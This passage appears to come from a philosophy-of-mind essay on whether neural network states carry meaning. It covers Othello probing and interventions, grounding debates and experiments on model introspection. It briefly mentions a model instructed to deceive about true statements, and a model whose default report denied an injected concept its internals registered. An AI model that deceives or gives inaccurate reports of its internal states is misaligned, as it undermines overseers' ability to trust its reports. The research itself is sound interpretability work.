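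The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because the error rate barely changed when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. They therefore looked for a record of the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

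The linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7 percent at the best layer, while their error rate on an untrained network stayed above 25 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that was "nonlinear in an essential way".

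Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels, so that their linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the highest accuracy they report for each kind of probe at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
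|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter, suppose one number in the network is +1 when the disc on a certain square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours".

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Relation to the player | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
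| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from this number, but not "black", because a black disc gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Adding a second number for whose turn it is, +1 for Black and −1 for White, doesn't help a linear probe. But a nonlinear probe can calculate "black" by multiplying the two numbers, which gives +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. As with "*a* differs from *b*" in the two-bit system, the probe's success doesn't show that the network also makes this calculation.

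This also roughly accounts for the 75 percent. About 53 percent of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be correct about 76 percent of the time.

The first researchers had used the wrong frame of reference. The labels "black" and "white" suit a spectator, for whom a disc stays the same colour until someone traps it. But the network has to predict moves for both players, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that it alternates between them as the list of moves grows. If we describe the discs as "mine" and "yours", the same rules apply to both players, whereas a description in terms of black and white would need a separate version for each. "Mine" is also indexical in Clancey's sense, since which discs it applies to depends on whose turn it is. The spectator's labels described the board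 accurately but made the network's record of it look more complicated than it was.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and found other signs that the network's own calculations followed the players' turns. For example, some of its components attended only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and reports up to 99 percent accuracy in matching their internal states to positions on the board.

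### Editing the board

Both groups also tested whether the network used its record of the board. In each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until their nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If eight moves were legal, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

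Without the adjustment, the predictions contained 2.68 such errors on average, because they still fitted the original board. With it, the average was 0.12. On a second set of boards that no legal game could produce, the average after adjustment was 0.06, so the network wasn't just recalling familiar positions.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method to make their changes. They added a fixed list of numbers for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer. The average was 0.10 errors, which they took to confirm that their interpretation matched how the network used its states.

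Comparing the two sets of experiments supports a weaker conclusion than that. Edits based on "black" and "white" had worked almost as well as edits based on "mine" and "yours", because on any one turn they are the same edits. When Black is about to move, changing a disc from white to black also changes it from "yours" to "mine". Similarly, an experimenter who changed "*a* differs from *b*" by flipping *a* would see the output change, even though the system doesn't use the difference.

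The same addition works whichever player is about to move, which is better evidence for "mine" and "yours". An addition for "black" would have to be reversed after every move. So the interventions give a reason to prefer one set of labels, but only when we compare their effects across turns.

### What an intervention leaves open

"Mine" and "yours" are still an observer's words, since the network isn't a player, owns no discs and, in this version, isn't trying to win. Someone could instead label the same states "same colour as the next disc" and "opposite colour to the next disc". These labels would fit every recording and intervention equally well, because they apply to the same squares at every point in every game.

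Nanda and colleagues raise a similar problem with an imaginary network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects. In Newton's law, the force depends on the square of the distance. Suppose one unit's activity equals that square, so it is 9 when the objects are 3 metres apart. We could say the unit represents distance in a nonlinear form or represents squared distance directly. Changing the activity from 9 to 16 would alter the calculated force as both descriptions predict.

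The same thing happens with the model that Tiwari and colleagues told to deceive. When they removed the shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Answers didn't become more accurate overall. The features therefore influence the answer, but they could do so either by representing a statement as true or by pushing the model towards the word "True". The frog's signal, discussed earlier, is ambiguous in a similar way, since it could mean "there is a fly" or "strike here".

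Further interventions can rule out some of these interpretations. For instance, researchers could ask for the answer in other words and see whether the same features still matter. But no experiment can distinguish between descriptions that agree in every case. Choosing between those requires a theory of content, such as Millikan's, in which a state's content is what has to be true for the part of the system that uses the state to do its job.

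Such a theory would also have to say what the Othello network's states are about. A program generated the 20 million random games as lists of moves, and nobody played them on a board, so the square that a probe labels "mine" needn't correspond to any physical disc. We could say that the state is about an abstract board defined by the rules, or just about the list of moves so far, from which anyone can work out the board. Changing the state has the same effect on the predictions in either case.

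It is also unclear what counts as a mistake by the network. Towards the end of a game, the probes' readings match the actual position less well, although the network still usually predicts legal moves. In many of these late positions, it settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty, so it may not need a complete record of the board. An observer who says the network got the board wrong assumes that it was supposed to get the board right, but its training scored only its next-move predictions.

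## Language models, 2020–2026

The Othello network outputs moves such as "A4", whereas a large language model writes ordinary sentences. English speakers understand a sentence like "The kettle is hot" at once, so it is much harder for them to notice that they are interpreting it. The two engineers who read the same byte, one as 65 and the other as A, could see that each reading depended on a convention, but people rarely notice the conventions of their own language.

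A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). The dispute is about whether this training gives the model's internal states meaning for the model itself.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

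In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone can't teach a system what words mean. They imagined two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen most of what the castaways write about, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns in their signals. After a while it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

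On this argument, the castaways supply all the meaning they find in the octopus's replies. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus doesn't intend to communicate anything about coconuts. It is much like Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if a castaway asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute the argument about meaning. If the octopus's ordinary replies don't show that its signals mean anything to it, better replies needn't either.

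In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, their survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that, because pre-training rewarded only token prediction, predicting tokens is all a model does. By the same reasoning, frogs would do nothing but reproduce, since natural selection favoured frogs that left more young. Researchers have to study a trained model to find out what it does.

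### Five senses of "grounding"

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their paper on the "vector grounding problem" in 2023 and published the final version in 2026. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The problem is how these vectors could be about things in the world without depending on an interpreter, given that the model only does arithmetic on them.

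People use "grounding" in at least five ways, which Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate with the word "dog".

| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

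They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. An internal image of a dog needs a connection to dogs, just as the word "dog" does. They allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people make with them.

This criticism applies even though Harnad's icons came from the senses and so had a causal link to the world. That causal link, rather than the further link between word and image, connects the system to dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant sense of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

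Researchers still use the word "grounding" in other senses. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026) describes symbol grounding as the way words acquire meaning by connecting to sensorimotor experience, and traces it to computations in a model's middle layers. This finding could be correct without establishing whether the model's states refer to anything.

### Can feedback point a model at the world?

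Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from theories like Millikan's, Neander's and Shea's. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

The first condition is easier to meet. People write about things they have seen and done, so their writing carries information about those things. A model's link to them is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have only heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model trained on text depends on other people's reports for everything, whereas a person who has never seen uranium has at least handled other metals.

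The second condition is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next token depends only on what the text says next. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training. In one method, people compare two answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If the judges always prefer the more accurate answer, such as "Canberra" over "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, then over many comparisons this training strengthens whatever internal states help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts about the world, so a state can be wrong by a standard that comes from the model's own training, whether or not anyone interprets it.

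However, the judges can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose the castaways discover the octopus and start giving it a fish for correct messages about where to find fresh water. The messages they reward will depend on how they check whether a message is correct.

| The octopus's message | Fact | Castaway's belief | Fish if the castaway judges from memory | Fish if the castaway goes to look |
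|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is water in the north" | Water | Water | Yes | Yes |
| "There is water in the east" | No water | Water | Yes | No |
| "There is water in the west" | Water | No water | No | Yes |

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* (2026) objects to claims about what language models represent, arguing that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The same objection applies to the octopus example, where a castaway who judges from memory is training the octopus to say what the castaway already believes.

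Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the castaway's beliefs are mostly true, and that this is why the octopus's messages are useful. But the training would still favour a believed falsehood over a disbelieved truth. The objection is therefore strong when judges rely on memory, but much weaker when they check the claims. If training runs a model's code and rewards only code that works, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. So even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about how states acquire content, a model's states might be about the world in some subjects and about people's opinions in others.

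The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection, that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" such as fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that fine-tuning can explain why models' states have content without explaining why the models are impressive. This seems right, since simple animals have states with content, and a complex machine could produce impressive results without having such states.

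A reader of their later blog post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work, and that a human judges the success in both cases. The first point shows that the account's conditions are easy to meet, since a steam controller tuned by trial and error might also meet them. The second point isn't decisive, because a breeder who selects sheepdogs by how well they herd doesn't thereby decide what the dogs' perceptions are about.

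### Finding the state that is wrong

Even if post-training gives some of a model's states the function of tracking facts, someone still has to find those states. Millière and Buckner describe probes that researchers trained to separate true statements from false ones, but that did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A probe that had learned to recognise simple, positive sentences like those in an encyclopedia, for example, could accept "Paris is in France" but fail on "Paris is not in France".

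Millière and Buckner also describe a way to test whether an error comes from a state that misrepresents something. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". Researchers check whether a probe reads the subject as singular from the model's activity. If it does, they change the activity so that the probe reads "plural", leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then writes "are", this is evidence that the original state caused the error. But the test alone can't show that the state misrepresented the subject as well as causing the error. Millière and Buckner say that this requires a theory of content that specifies what the state was supposed to track.

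Predicting text directly rewards a model for tracking grammatical number, because number is a feature of the sentence itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that, in a few domains, pre-training can also produce internal states about the world, because tracking the situation a text describes can take less memory than storing every way of describing it. Their main example is the Othello network's record of the board. Millière and Buckner add that later research found the network relying on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. The network may therefore track many squares without having one consistent record of the board.

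This account makes content depend on history, so it faces a version of the Swampman problem. Suppose a new model's parameters are set at random and, by coincidence, exactly match those of a trained model. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states would be about anything. A researcher with complete access to both models could not tell which was which. Even brief training could start to give the untrained model's states content.

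### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from the same reasoning that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They aren't necessary if feedback on text is enough. To show that cameras and bodies aren't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, and SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks spoken instructions down into steps.

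SayCan supports their conclusion well. Its developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot's actions succeeded. If the robot drops a cup, the language model doesn't change, so its word "cup" is no more closely connected to cups than before.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about CLIP is less convincing. They doubt that its training selects for anything beyond matching images with captions, but one could equally say that a language model's pre-training selects for nothing beyond predicting tokens. If tracking the Othello board is an efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs may be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with their captions. They need a reason to treat the two cases differently, and the clear rules of Othello provide only part of one.

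Newer robots learn from images, instructions and movements together, so their training can favour states that help them act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such training can add to whatever reference a model already has. In their blog post they also ask which part of a system has the content when the system combines a language model with a memory, a planner and other tools. The history that gives content to a state in one part needn't give content to states in the other parts.

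Someone who thinks that meaning requires consciousness would reject this approach whether or not a robot is involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models are conscious or understand language, and they don't think that edge-detecting neurons in an animal's brain understand edges.

### Words that refer through other people

A model's words might refer to things even if none of its internal states do. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of uses that goes back to the original naming. For example, someone who wrongly believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, and knows nothing else about him, can still talk about Einstein. Millière and Buckner write that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used this idea to argue that a model's words can refer too, if the model counts as a member of the community that uses them.

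Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. It isn't clear that a language model can intend anything. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since it makes the model keep using names as its training text does. Jessica Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough without the intention.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names* rejects Koch's chain and relies on the designers' intentions instead. It argues that training uses people's writing only as data about word sequences, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. But the designers meant the model to give true answers, and the essay argues that this makes the model's sentences true or false. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions.

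The designers' intentions alone can't determine what a name in a model's output refers to. A designer who has never heard of a village can't specifically intend its name to refer to it. At most, the designer can intend the model to use names as other people do, and then the name refers to the village because of how other people use it. The essay's example of a bank's automatic e-mail works this way. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and "Samuel" in a message refers to one of them because of what that customer wrote on a form.

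Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies whose output gets its meaning from the human writing behind it. Such output has derived meaning, as a printed timetable does. A model's sentence about Canberra could therefore be about Canberra whatever content the model's internal states have, so understanding the sentence does not by itself tell a reader anything about those states.

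New names are harder to explain by inherited reference. Suppose a model draws a robot out of typed characters and calls its left antenna "Zib". Nobody has used the name for this antenna before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has the necessary intentions if attributing them best explains its behaviour, which is close to Dennett's view. Pepp suggests a simpler ability to have an object in mind. Her suggestion would need support from facts about the model's internal states, so the question about those states still has to be answered, at least for new names.

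Others deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and argue that a model can learn such meanings from how words relate to one another. Millière and Buckner object that statistical relations between words may not amount to the inferences this theory of meaning requires, and conclude that the dispute depends heavily on which theory of meaning people start from.

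### What a good answer about kluben shows

Some researchers have tried to test models' grounding by asking them questions. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, told models about an unknown object called "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to invent a story about kluben, describe the inner traits it would have if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. Oka tested 13 model versions, including ChatGPT 4o and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, five times each. Each answer could earn up to 10 points on each of six criteria, such as accuracy, creativity, coherence and style.

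Several commercial models consistently scored high, and Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to deal with the problem. The scores may well measure how consistently a model can develop an unfamiliar idea. But kluben doesn't exist, so the models can't have shown that they connect the word to kluben. They were given a description in English and answered in English. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, this is a test of relational grounding, since a model can do well by connecting "kluben" to "warm" and "warm" to other words.

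A test with real objects wouldn't settle the question either. The randomly created duplicate of a trained model would get the same score as the original, although on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory only the original's states have content. A frog would score zero on any such test, even though its states are among the best candidates for content that doesn't depend on an interpreter. So a high score is neither sufficient nor necessary for having content, at least on theories that base content on history.

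### Asking a model about its own states

Unlike a frog, a language model can be asked what is happening inside it, but a fluent answer may have nothing to do with its current states. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works. The paper's appendix includes an exchange in which ChatGPT describes the basis of this account as "Source, not introspection". ChatGPT had learned from published descriptions of language models, so its account could be accurate without being based on its current states.

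To test whether a report depends on a state, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this test on several models, including Anthropic's Claude. The researchers recorded a model's activity while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on a control text. In a new conversation, they told the model that they might inject a "thought", added the difference to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials, they added nothing.

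Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time when the researchers used the best layer and strength. Some other models did so less often. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection straight away, before it had written anything from which it could infer the concept, so the detection must have happened in its internal activity. If it had first written something in capitals and then reported a thought about capitals, it could have worked this out from its own text.

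In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model's default answer was that nothing had happened, but its internal activity showed clear signs of detection. The researchers found these signs with a "logit lens", which takes the model's last step, turning activity into scores for words, and applies it to earlier layers. The signs became weaker in the final layers.

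Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3 percent to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, as the information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine concepts were equally common, perfect identification would have required log₂9, or about 3.17 bits. The model's answers therefore depended on the injected concept but fell far short of fully identifying it.

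These experiments are good evidence that some of a model's reports about its internal states are caused by those states. They also show that a model's denial that it has a state is poor evidence that the state is absent. But they don't establish what the injected state meant to the model. The researchers called the pattern "all caps" after the text they got it from. To the model, the same pattern might represent emphasis or shouting, and a model that answered "shouting" would be giving the nearest English word for whatever the pattern does.

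The questions also supply much of the vocabulary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints the full instructions for a similar experiment. They tell the model that the researcher can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its "mind", and then ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A second language model judges the answers. Its instructions warn that "I detect" followed by the name of a thing suggests physically detecting the thing rather than a thought. This rule helps the judge score answers consistently, but a model has to describe its state as a thought to pass. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that it isn't obvious how philosophers' definitions of introspection apply to such mechanisms.

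### States that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to find such states without asking the model anything (*Anthropic's New Paper*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the lens finds, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) write the calculation as softmax(*W J a*), where *a* is the activity at one layer and *J* describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. *W* is the model's last step, which gives each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that raising one number in a layer by 1 usually raises the score for "spider" by 3 and the score for "web" by 1. If that number is 2, it contributes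 6 to "spider" and 2 to "web", so "spider" will tend to appear higher in the lens's list.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, illustrates the idea by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without first writing "spider", and the lens is meant to reveal such unwritten steps. The lens alone shows only that the model's internal state tends to lead to the word "spider". If researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and the answer changed from eight to six, this would show that the model uses the state to work out the number of legs.

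The lens can also miss information that a model has. Dimofte and colleagues studied two models that moved through simple mazes, writing out their reasoning before choosing up, down, left or right. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and made it answer, to find out which way it would go at that point. They then tried to predict this answer from the model's activity, first by taking the direction the lens scored highest, and then with trained probes at positions where the lens gave direction words a high probability. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

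| Model | Lens alone | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.6% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.2% | 50.3% | 62.1% |

The models could put the direction into words, since the correct answers came from the models themselves. The lens still performed close to chance, at least for GPT-OSS-20B. It helped locate where in the reasoning to apply a probe, but the words it ranked highest often weren't the ones the model would have given. Dimofte and colleagues describe this as work in progress and make no claim about whether the models use the information the probes detect.

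In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the states that the lens finds a "reportable subframe". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, distinguishes these states from the model's own working space, which the states can only approximate. *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt to replicate the method on the older model GPT-2.

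### Why a report may need interpreting

The lens can describe a state only with words from the model's vocabulary, most of which come from human writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that a model's states may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts. A model's training differs greatly from a human life, so it may group things in ways that no language has a word for. The lens would still list the nearest words, and a reader could easily mistake the list for a translation.

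The Othello network shows how this could happen even when reports are accurate. Suppose a language model tracks an Othello board in the same way, with a state that registers whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. If someone asks the colour of a particular black disc, the model answers "black" on either player's turn, although its state for that disc registers "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's.

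Both answers are true, and both depend on the state in the right way, because the answer would change to "white" if researchers changed the state on either turn. But someone who concluded that the state represents black discs would make the same mistake as the researchers whose first probes looked for "black" and "white". The model combines the state with whose turn it is at some point before it answers, and observers can't tell this from the answer.

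Asking the model "Do you represent this disc as black or as yours?" might not help. Its answer could come from text about Othello networks in its training data, or could simply be whichever description its training made more likely. To check the answer, researchers would have to compare the model's internal state across turns, as they did with an Othello network that couldn't answer questions.
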